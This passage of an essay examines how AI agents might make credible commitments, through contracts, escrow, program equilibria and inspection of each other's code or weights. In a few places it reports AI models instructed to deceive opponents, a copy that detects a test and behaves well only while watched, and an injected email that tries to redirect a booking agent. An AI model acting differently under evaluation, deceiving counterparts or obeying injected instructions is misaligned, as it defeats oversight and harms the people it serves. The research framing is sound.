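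The two studies also start from very different levels of cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma stories of *GT-HARMBENCH*, two copies of a model both cooperated 47% of the time on average, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and gave only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium action about 91% of the time, which is much closer to the near-total defection in *CoopEval*, whose prompts described abstract games.

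### Who proposes the terms, and who goes first

The contract with a fine of 2.5 took effect only if both players agreed to it. Players might instead make binding promises without each other's consent. Jackson and Wilkie showed in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000, final version 2005) that such promises need not lead to cooperation, even when everyone knows the payoffs and enforcement is free and perfect.

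The obvious pair of promises looks promising. Each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma offers to pay the other 2 for cooperating, which cancels the gain from defecting. If both offers stand, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and each player ends up with 3. However, each player can do better by making a different offer. Suppose Column keeps the offer of 2, but Row instead promises to pay Column 1.1 for every cooperative move that either player makes. After all the payments, the game becomes:

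| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2.8, 3.2 | 0.9, 4.1 |
| Row defects | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Row now does better by defecting, whatever Column does. Knowing this, Column cooperates and gets 1.1 instead of 1. Row then gets 3.9 instead of 3, so the original pair of offers was not stable.

Jackson and Wilkie's general test is based on what each player could get if it alone could make promises. In a two-player game, no outcome can last if it gives either player less than that amount. Here, each player could get almost 4 by defecting and paying the other slightly more than 1 to cooperate. Mutual cooperation fails the test because it produces only 6 in total, and giving both players that amount would take almost 8. Promises of payment can even destroy a good equilibrium that existed without them. The results are more favourable to cooperation with three or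 more players.

The failure comes from how the players set the terms, and later work changed the procedure. According to *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012), the economists Ellingsen and Paltseva extended the model so that players propose contracts which the others can sign or reject. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied a mediator-like process that collects the promised payments, can end the round of promises and then enforces the transfers. *CoopEval* followed the same principle by requiring players to accept a contract, which helps explain why its models could cooperate where Jackson and Wilkie's players could not.

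Timing also matters, because a player who can commit first, and make the commitment depend on what the other does, may take most of the gains. Suppose Row irrevocably commits to cooperating 40% of the time if Column cooperates, and never if Column defects. Column gets an average of 1.2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so Column cooperates, and Row gets an average of 4.2. Both do better than under mutual defection, but Row gets nearly all of the improvement.

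Smart contracts could make this kind of commitment easy. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model a smart contract as a way for a player to delete some of its future moves. In their model, being able to deploy a contract first never hurts a player, because the player can always deploy an empty one. In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach, one player chooses whether to give a coin to a second player, who can then start a nuclear war that destroys both. The threat of war is normally not credible, so the first player keeps the coin. If the second player can deploy a contract that automatically starts the war when the coin is withheld, the first player hands it over.

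The same researchers apply the idea to trade in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024). Several sellers offer identical goods that are worth 1 to a buyer and cost nothing to produce. If the buyer doesn't mind waiting, competition drives the price to zero. But the first seller can publish a contract that undercuts any rival who refuses to commit to an even higher price. The rivals commit to higher prices, so the first seller charges 1 and the buyer gains nothing from the trade. Landis and Schwartzbach do not think anyone could carry out this attack on the blockchains of 2024, partly because those systems can run only a limited set of instructions.

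Safeguards can be vulnerable to the same tactics. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two published designs for escrow, an arrangement in which a third party or program holds the payment until a trade is complete. In one design, a seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute delivery of an item that arrived, and so to lose a deposit. The other design resists such attacks. Designers of escrow systems therefore have to check what happens when users can deploy their own contracts around them.

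### Gaps in the terms and problems of enforcement

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a contract can cover all four outcomes. Contracts outside such small games leave things out, because nobody can foresee every case, and their wording may be unclear. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models cope with this. Two copies of a model move across a board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each move. Each player starts with chips of mostly one colour, so on many boards a player needs the other's help to reach the goal. Players score points for reaching the goal and for keeping chips.

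Without contracts, players could promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises. The six models broke an average of 32% of them, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. The researchers then let the models negotiate a contract before play. In one version, another model turned the agreed terms into a structured list that software enforced. The players' joint score rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum.

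Plain-language contracts did less well. For these, a judge model reread the negotiation at every turn and decided whether it covered the move. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal 79% of the time with software-enforced contracts, 61% with no contract and only 46% with plain-language contracts. Both kinds of contract covered roughly 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed two chips from the other, so they still had to trade for the rest. Players traded less under plain-language contracts, and when they refused a trade they usually cited the contract as the reason. They did worse than with no contract because they relied too much on an incomplete one.

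Contracts also failed to benefit both sides when one player could reach the goal alone. Software-enforced contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68%, but the stronger player's score did not rise significantly. Wyse and colleagues suggest that models in the stronger position may have settled for balanced terms because they did not see how to use their advantage. More capable negotiators might well see how to use it. The study is fairly small, with most models playing each board only once under each type of contract.

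Even a complete contract needs someone to establish what happened and impose the consequences. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that legal contracts are costly to enforce and that mediators may pursue interests of their own. A judge or mediator paid a share of the deal, for example, could have a reason to favour one side. The law does not generally recognise AI agents as persons who must answer for a breach, although the people or companies behind them may be liable. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, add that imposing a legal duty on an agent would not by itself give it a reason to care. Similarly, a deposit deters an agent only if the agent's choices respond to the loss of its owner's money.

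One proposal is to prevent breaches instead of punishing them. The agent works in a sealed environment and can affect the outside world only through approved tools. Before each use of a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. A small program checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It cannot book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, because it cannot prove that the hotel meets the standard. If a malicious email tells it to send the passport elsewhere, the program blocks that too. Once the bookings are complete and the visa has been granted, the program releases €300 to the agency without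 the family's approval.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold throughout for any agent, including a hostile one, provided that the tools behave as described and the environment is sealed. Both sides can use attestation to verify which software is running before they sign. However, the system cannot correct a contract that specifies the wrong thing. A formula also cannot decide whether a hotel is good, so the parties choose an AI model and a prompt in advance and agree to accept the model's ratings. Anyone who can mislead the model could exploit this.

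### Devices available in late 2026

AI agents can already move money, which they need to do to post deposits or pay compensation. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) reports that Mastercard launched a service in June for transactions between agents. The cryptocurrency protocol x402 handles small automatic payments, and COINTURK's *Kripto ve Büyük Teknoloji Şirketleri, Yapay Zeka Tabanlı Ticarette Ödeme Doğrulama Yarışında* reports that it had handled more than 100 million transactions by the end of 2025. The ability to pay does not by itself commit an agent to paying, since the agent can still decline.

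Google's Agent Payments Protocol comes closer to one. IBM's *AI gets a wallet* describes how a shopper signs a digital mandate that sets price limits, timing and other conditions, and the agent can complete a purchase that meets them. If a seller refused any payment outside the mandate, an agent with a $500 limit could not agree to pay $900 for a phone. A seller who could see the limit would have reason to believe it, much as with Schelling's buyer. But the shopper can sign a new mandate with a higher limit, so a patient seller may still hold out. The mandate proves what the shopper authorised, but not whether the seller delivered.

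Escrow can help secure delivery and payment between agents. The Merkle's *Virtuals And dAI Launch ERC-8183 To Enable Trustless Agentic Commerce On Ethereum* describes a draft standard, proposed in early 2026, for locking an agent's payment in a smart contract until another agent has finished a job. This assures the worker that the money exists and the client that it will not be released too early. Both must still trust an evaluator, which may be the client itself, to decide whether the work is acceptable, although the standard's promoters call it trustless. According to COINTURK, the draft itself warns that a dishonest evaluator could approve or refuse payments at will, and advises adding further safeguards for large sums.

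For dealings between organisations, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends smart contracts and other binding devices, named arbitrators, and human approval before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value commitment. It also recommends cancellation periods, so that the victim of an exploitative agreement can undo it, though only at human speed. Cancellation periods protect a buyer whose agent has signed a foolish deal, but they also make the deal less binding. If the buyer has a week to withdraw, the seller has little reason to rely on the deal until the week is over.

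## Programs that read each other before acting

Deposits and contracts need somebody to hold the money or apply the terms. Players that are programs can instead read each other's code and cooperate only if the other side will too.

In a program game, each player submits a program without knowing what the other has submitted. Each program then receives the other's text as input and outputs an action in an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, which determines the players' payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player could gain by changing only their own program. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the concept with an example of two programmers deciding whether to open their disk space to the public. The concept relies on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other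 programs can read.

The program game combines inspection with commitment, because players cannot swap programs after the reading begins. Inspection alone would achieve little, since a player could display a cooperative program, wait for the other side to respond, and then run a different one.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. His programming language gives each program access to its own text. In other languages, a standard trick lets a program reproduce its own text while running.

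Suppose that Row and Column both submit this program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If Column submits any other program, the texts differ and Row's program defects. Column then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both worse than 3. The same reasoning applies to Row, so two players who meet only once can cooperate in equilibrium without a court or a mediator.

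Defecting still gives a player a better outcome than cooperating against any fixed action by the other player. But neither player can now switch to defection without changing the other's action, because the switch changes the text that the other program reads.

The program is older than the concept of program equilibrium. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit it to McAfee and Howard, who described versions of it in 1984 and 1988. They call it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with identical programs. Tennenholtz recognised that two people who each submit CliqueBot are in equilibrium, and extended the idea to other games.

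### Fair and unfair agreements

Tennenholtz's extension is a folk theorem, a result that many outcomes can be equilibria as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is 1, because the worst one player can do to the other is defect, and the best reply to defection earns 1. Program equilibria can therefore produce any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, including at random, as long as both averages are at least 1.

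The proof uses a more elaborate CliqueBot. Its text contains a plan for both players, and when run, it checks which player it is acting for. If the other program's text is identical, it carries out its own player's part of the plan. If not, it takes the action that holds the other player to the minimum payoff. As long as the plan gives each player at least that minimum, neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

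The plan does not have to be fair. Suppose it tells Column to cooperate every time and Row to defect with probability *q*. Row's average payoff is then 3(1 − *q*) + 5*q* = 3 + 2*q*, and Column's is 3(1 − *q*).

| Row's chance of defecting | Row's average payoff | Column's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3.67 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 4.33 | 1 |

All four rows are equilibrium outcomes. In the last one, Column cooperates every time and gets exactly what it would get from mutual defection. Column still cannot gain by submitting another program, because Row's program would then always defect and leave Column with 1 at most. If Row defected more than two-thirds of the time, Column would do better to submit a program that defects.

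Equilibria can also be wasteful without favouring either player. A plan in which each player independently cooperates half the time gives each an average payoff of 2.25. Mutual defection, the outcome of the original game, is also still an equilibrium, because if both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by submitting a different one. Letting programs read each other's code therefore makes a game with one bad equilibrium more like the pie game, which has many possible agreements.

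Programs are only one way to write a conditional commitment. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) covers conditional commitments in general, including those in contracts between people or institutions. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet published this working paper in 2010 as *A commitment folk theorem*. In the paper's model, each player can choose a commitment device whose action depends on the devices the others choose, or decline to commit. Fortnow notes in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* that this version of the folk theorem also covers correlated play, in which the players' actions depend on a shared random event.

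Correlation is useful in the version of the pie game where each player may demand only 60 or 40. Two devices could use one coin toss to decide which player demands 60 and which demands 40, so the demands never clash and each player averages 50. If the players had to randomise separately, their best equal average would be about 41.7, because sometimes both would demand 60 and get nothing.

### Why exact copies are not enough

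A CliqueBot defects against a program that behaves exactly as it does but has one extra comment in its code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses this example to show how fragile the equilibrium is. The comment would lower both players' payoffs from 3 to 1. Two developers working separately, perhaps in different programming languages, have almost no chance of producing identical text. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

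A program that can work out whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate is more useful than one that relies on a list of approved partners. Somebody would have to choose the partners on such a list in advance and add an entry for each new version. Researchers have developed two ways for a program to predict whether another will cooperate, one based on mathematical proof and the other on simulation.

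### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because a short proof exists, and defects against one that always defects, because no proof exists if the rules of proof never lead to false conclusions. The same condition guarantees that no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates.

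When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is harder to see. The first program cooperates only if it can prove that the second cooperates, which depends on whether the second can prove that the first cooperates, and so on, so the search for a proof seems bound to run forever or give up.

Löb's theorem applies to proof systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If such a system can prove that having a proof would make a statement true, it can also prove the statement itself. Most statements don't meet this condition, but "both FairBots cooperate" does, because it follows from the code that a proof of this statement would make both programs' searches succeed, and both programs would then cooperate.

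In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) outline why the theorem holds in this case, roughly as follows.

1. Take a sentence S that means "if S has a proof, then both programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose that S has a proof. The programs can verify that this proof exists, and combining that fact with S gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
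3. Each program finds the second proof and cooperates. So if S has a proof, both programs cooperate.
4. Step 3 has just established S, so S does have a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The argument works without tracing the endless chain of one program reasoning about the other, and it doesn't require the programs to have the same text. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, as do many that use different proof systems. A pair of FairBots is also an equilibrium, because an opponent could earn more than 3 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which cannot happen.

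FairBot misses some gains because it cooperates even with programs that would cooperate regardless of what it did. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with its own copies and with FairBot. Reading code also lets it identify unconditional cooperators, which it can safely exploit by defecting, earning 5 instead of 3.

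A real program cannot search through proofs forever. Critch (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a length limit, and two FairBots with the same limit cooperate if that limit is large enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the size of the required limit as an open problem. A limit that is too small can change the outcome even in simple cases. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. With a limit of ten characters, it cannot prove even that an unconditional defector will defect, so it cooperates and gets a payoff of 0.

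Checking every string of characters in order would also take far too long, since the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that their result holds for any search order. If both programs began with the proof that they will cooperate, each would finish in a fraction of a second. They also show that the argument still works if the programs act with some randomness. If each program cooperates 90% of the time once it has proved that the other cooperates at least 90% of the time, both cooperate at least 80% of the time.

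### A lenient program that defects against itself

Critch and colleagues describe FairBot's mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. They call it CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It looks friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates with it, so one might expect two copies to cooperate easily.

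If a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, two copies of it will defect against each other. The Löb argument also works with "cooperate" replaced by "defect". A proof that both copies will defect would make both of them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and both copies find it if their proof-search limit is large enough. Each copy gets 1, whereas two copies of the stricter FairBot get 3 each.

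Critch and colleagues presented the FairBot case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who had around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% expected the search to run out and the programs to defect. The poll was informal, but it suggests that even people with relevant training cannot reliably predict the outcomes of these games by intuition.

Critch and colleagues argue that two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection. If they open their records to each other while keeping a policy like CUPOD's, they may start a conflict that secrecy had prevented. They would do better to adopt a policy like FairBot's before opening their records.

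### What computer-checked proofs have settled

Because these games are counterintuitive and the proofs are easy to get wrong, researchers have begun checking the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The first version, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), covered nine programs and all 45 possible pairings, including each program against its own copy. An automated AI system then proved 40 of the 45 results again without help.

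*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to twelve programs and settles 69 of their 78 pairings. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean.

Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. They built a proof system in which swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. CUPOD is FairBot with the labels swapped, so the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates. In the running example, FairBot gets 5 and CUPOD gets 0.

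They also found a mistake in the 2022 paper, which described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will defect". The paper gave as an easy example that this program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but with a large enough search limit it defects against everyone. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. If the program proved its statement, it would defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the statement would be true whatever the opponent did. This is another self-fulfilling statement, so by Löb's theorem it has a proof.

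The nine unsettled pairings all involve a program that acts because its search for a proof has failed. Suppose FairBot faces a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is CUPOD. The opponent is FairBot, so the search fails and the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, FairBot would have to prove, within its own length limit, that the program's search, which has the same limit, fails. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. If it does, both players get 3. Otherwise, FairBot defects and gets 5.

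### Cooperation by simulation

Proving things about even short programs is hard. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. But a program can run another program without proving anything about it, and then respond to its output.

The obvious design runs the other program and copies its action. If both players submit this design, each program keeps running the other and neither ever reaches an answer. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) prevents this by having the program cooperate with some small probability without running the other program, and otherwise run the other program and copy its action.

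Suppose this probability is 5%. When two such programs meet, every run has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so the chain ends after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, the one that was running it copies that action, and so on back to the start. Both players cooperate and get 3. The program cooperates with an unconditional defector 5% of the time, so the defector averages 1.2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The program averages 0.95 in that match, slightly less than the 1 it would get by always defecting, so a defector can exploit it a little.

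Oesterheld compares this design to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Each simulation acts as an earlier round, so two programs that meet only once can behave as if they had a history. The design also treats programs that behave the same way alike, even if their code differs. Oesterheld (2022) states in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the two players don't have to choose the same probability of cooperating outright.

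Simulation has a weakness when a program cheats only occasionally. Cooper and colleagues use a game in which one player has $3 and may keep it or send it to a second player. Sending the money doubles it to $6, and the second player can return $4 or keep everything. Suppose the first player's program simulates the second's once and sends the money if the simulation returns $4. If the second player's program always returns $4, that player earns $2. But a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time still passes the test three times in four. It earns $3 on average when it passes, which makes $2.25 overall.

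The first player's program can remove the gain from occasional cheating by running two independent simulations and sending the money only if the second player's program returns $4 in both. A program that cheats occasionally then passes only nine times in sixteen and earns about $1.69. The first program can run these simulations without starting another regress because the second never simulates anyone. Repeated sampling is harder to arrange when both programs simulate each other.

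Cooper and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the programs can all read the same sequence of random numbers. The programs use the sequence to agree on how deep the simulations go, and can then support nearly every outcome the folk theorem allows, including in games with more than two players. The number of simulations would grow very quickly, but many are duplicates, so storing and reusing their results keeps the running time manageable.

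Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve everything that text matching can. Their proof uses a game in which three pirates can split 30 pieces of gold equally or try to grab 14 each, and a grab is punished only if both of the other pirates hire lawyers. If the first pirate's program grabs the gold three-quarters of the time, and each of the others independently notices three-quarters of the time, they both hire lawyers only nine times in sixteen. The first pirate then averages 10.75 pieces, more than the 10 from an equal split. No design based purely on simulation can make the equal split stable in this game.

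### Reading private information

In all these games, both sides know the payoffs, but bargainers often don't, and each may have reason to hide what it knows. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries on the verge of war over some territory. The first offers a division without knowing whether the second has a strong army. The second could let inspectors see its army, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first could then attack. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it will offer less than a strong opponent would accept, and if the second country's army is in fact strong, war follows.

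Suppose the second country could instead submit a device that admits inspectors only if the first country's device commits that country to a fair division and to not attacking the weak point. The second country could then prove its strength without exposing itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that devices of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect if the others punished it. They built such programs by extending Oesterheld's design. Their result assumes that players can withhold information but not fake it.

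### Many equilibria and no rule for choosing

In theory, if agents can read each other's true code and cannot change it afterwards, cooperation in a single encounter can be stable, even where promises alone would be worthless. But the theory doesn't predict that the agents will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium in which each player takes one definite action in the original game remains an equilibrium however much the programs reveal, and mutual defection is one such equilibrium.

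The researchers also looked at which equilibrium a population might reach. With eight programs, and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they found three groups of equilibria. In one, the programs always cooperate and each player gets 2. In another, they cooperate with each other 11 times in 18 and each player averages 1.5. In the third, they always defect and each player gets 0. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common, and every population ended in full cooperation. With a set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did.

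These simulations give some hope that programs can avoid mutual defection, but they can't show whether the resulting agreement will be fair. Each program makes a fixed choice to cooperate or defect against each opponent, so none can offer to defect two-thirds of the time. A population of these programs therefore never has to choose between an equal agreement and a lopsided one.

Programs may still be able to cooperate when they can only partly inspect each other. In a further experiment, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only an estimate of which program it was facing. When programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% confident of facing a suitable partner, full cooperation was impossible until the estimate removed 48% of the uncertainty about the other program's identity. At and above that level, every simulated population reached full cooperation. When programs cooperated only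 if they were certain, full cooperation required complete information.

The kind of information the signal reveals matters, as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if a player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, at least when players don't choose their programs at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

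Even if programs could read each other perfectly, that would not settle how to share the gains. Suppose two developers each submit a program of Tennenholtz's kind, and each program's plan gives its own developer 4.33 and the other developer 1. Each program reads the other correctly and finds that the texts differ. Unless the programs have some way to renegotiate, both defect, and each developer gets 1.

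## Whether one AI can check another's code or weights

In the theory of program games, programs read each other perfectly and nobody can replace a program afterwards. AI agents don't automatically meet either condition. Language models can already read code and written strategies fairly well, but an agent's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, instructions and surrounding software, which are much harder to read.

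### Reading programs

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models understand strategies written as code. They gave twelve models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates.

The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly 88.0% of the time after the researchers deleted the comments and replaced the programs' descriptive titles. It still scored 84.2% when they replaced every name in the code with a random string, so it must have largely followed the logic. Writing out the reasoning step by step greatly helped weaker models, raising one model's accuracy from 40% to 80%. Programs that act partly at random were harder to predict. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

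But a bargainer faces a harder problem, because the way a program treats an unconditional cooperator is weak evidence of how it would treat a partner that might retaliate. These programs were also easier to check because their programmers had no reason to disguise them.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each model wrote a new program, and the two programs then played ten rounds. The models could read the other side's previous program before writing, and each program also received the other's current code while it ran. The researchers told some models only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

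The programs used the other side's code most in the first stage and much less after that. The models were still reading their opponents' programs themselves, since only about 10% of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple programs resembling tit for tat, which respond to what the other side does and don't need to read its code. Models instructed to deceive tried more tricks but did not substantially outscore their opponents. Because the players met repeatedly, these results don't show how well the models would use code in a single encounter, where reading it is the only way to learn about the other side.

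*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports an earlier contest, held in 2013, in which 21 programs could read each other's code. The top three entries ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random. Each pair met only once, so luck affected the rankings. When a commenter ran the tournament another 100 times, the winner placed third on average, and the other two random entries placed sixth and seventh.

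The entry that came first in the reruns hardly relied on reading code either. It cooperated with three very simple cooperators. Against every other program, it waited nine seconds and then defected, a delay meant to make any program simulating it run out of time. The second-placed entry always defected in the original tournament, yet some programs cooperated with it, one of them because it found the word "quine", a term for a program that reproduces its own text, in the code. A language model would be less likely to make that mistake, but the contest shows that some entrants respond to having their code read by writing code that exploits the reader.

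### Reading strategies in plain language

An agent could also publish its strategy as ordinary text. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, tested this with nine short documents. In each encounter, one player controls a sum of 60 and either shares it equally or takes it all. A language model reads both players' documents and determines which choice the controlling player's strategy requires. Under Glass's payoffs, the other player gains about five times as much from a share as the controlling player loses by giving it.

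The highest-scoring strategy, Mirror, shares only with players that would share with it. Generous, which always shares, and Selfish, which always takes, had the two lowest scores. For each of them, another strategy in the set did at least as well against every opponent and better against some. The ranking depends on which nine strategies took part, since a new strategy could single out any one of them to punish.

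Models largely agreed on what the documents meant. Claude Opus 4.6 made the original 81 decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with 78. They disagreed on borderline cases, such as whether a strategy that shares with nearly everyone counts as subsidising selfish players.

When Mirror meets its own copy, its rule is equally consistent with both sharing and both taking. All three judge models chose sharing, although the text doesn't specify it, and Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned in a similar case that reciprocal strategies are cooperative in spirit. For FairBot and CUPOD, the code determines the result, and the two programs reach opposite ones. When a rule is written in prose, the outcome depends on how the reader interprets it, so two agents would need to know that they interpret such rules the same way.

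Strategies that understood each other did not always cooperate. One strategy, Cooperation coalition, takes from players that are generous to defectors. Another, Chivalry, treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. Both share with ordinary cooperators, but they take from each other because they differ in how they treat players that always share.

Every document in Glass's game is also accurate, because the judge carries out the strategy written in it. Outside the game, an agent could publish Mirror but follow Selfish. Unless something ties the document to the agent's behaviour, other agents have no guarantee that it will follow the strategy it publishes.

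### Why weights are harder to read

The whole policy of a program such as CliqueBot fits in a few lines of code, but a language model's policy is spread over billions of numbers, none of which means "cooperate" or "defect" on its own.

Weights are also only one part of an agent. In the negotiation competition, the ruthless agent and the one that built rapport ran on the same model, so nobody could have told them apart by inspecting only the weights. To predict what an agent will do, an inspector also needs to know its instructions, its tools, the contents of its memory and what the agent will read between the inspection and the decision.

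Interpretability research, which studies how networks produce their outputs, can link some patterns inside a model to recognisable concepts, but it is still far from predicting whether the model will accept a 40% share in a negotiation. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that an inspector may understand how an agent makes decisions and still be unable to predict its choice in a particular bargain. The essay compares this to scientists' failure to reproduce the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons from a map of their connections. A commenter replied that the map leaves out the strengths of those connections, whereas a network's weights include them.

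That difference matters because anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the agent and test how it behaves, which no human negotiator can do with a counterpart. Another commenter suggests that two agents of roughly human intelligence that can't interpret each other's weights could place copies of each other in invented situations, such as a chance to betray a partner, and watch what the copies do.

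However, the copy may detect that it is in a test. DiGiovanni and Clifton guard against this problem by giving their simulation-based programs no information about how deep in the chain of simulations they are. A program with that information could cooperate whenever another program was simulating it and defect in the real game. A language model has many more clues that it is in a test, such as an implausible story or a tool that returns odd results. Glass likewise warns that a system may be optimising how it appears in the very tests used to investigate it.

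Whether agents will be able to check each other's weights therefore depends on whether hiding an intention is easier than finding it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* expresses doubt about inspection between equally powerful agents. It suggests that agents might jointly build a far more powerful system to judge their honesty, but this would be worthwhile only if the resulting deals were worth more than the resources needed to run the system. One commenter expects scrutiny to be easier than concealment, at least between very large networks. None of the experiments in this section tests this, because the agents in them read code, prose or a similarity score, not weights.

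Agents could also make the problem smaller. The essay describes training a separate agent for a single bargain while the other side watches. The other side would then have a narrower system to understand, but it would still have to make sure that the original agent could not interfere with carrying out the deal.

### Which model is running

Analyzing a model helps only if that same model makes the decision. Attestation provides evidence of this through hardware or cryptography. In the hardware version, a chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded, and signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The other side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expected. It has to trust the manufacturer and believe that the operator hasn't tampered with the chip.

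In the cryptographic version, which needs no special chip, the operator publishes a fingerprint of the weights and then supplies, with each output, a mathematical proof that those weights produced it from a given input. The other side can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, so hardware attestation is more practical for large models.

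Both methods establish a model's identity but not how it will behave. The fingerprint is useful to someone who already knows something about the model, for example from testing it or running on it themselves.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling models how similar another agent was to them changed how they played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. When similarity wasn't mentioned, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time; the exception was GPT-4o. When the models were given a similarity score from 0% to 100%, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

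The models that cooperated mostly reasoned that a similar agent would probably make the same choice. Philosophers call this reasoning evidential decision theory, because it treats one's own choice as evidence about the other's. Suppose, with the usual payoffs, that the other agent matches one's choice with probability *s* and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns 3*s* and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when *s* exceeds one third. If the other agent instead does the opposite whenever it doesn't match, defecting earns 5 − 4*s*, and cooperating is better only when *s* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Critics of evidential decision theory reply that choosing to cooperate doesn't cause the other agent to cooperate, so defecting is still better. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason as these critics do. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's evaluations of its model Claude Opus 4.7, in which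 more capable models were more favourable to the evidential view.

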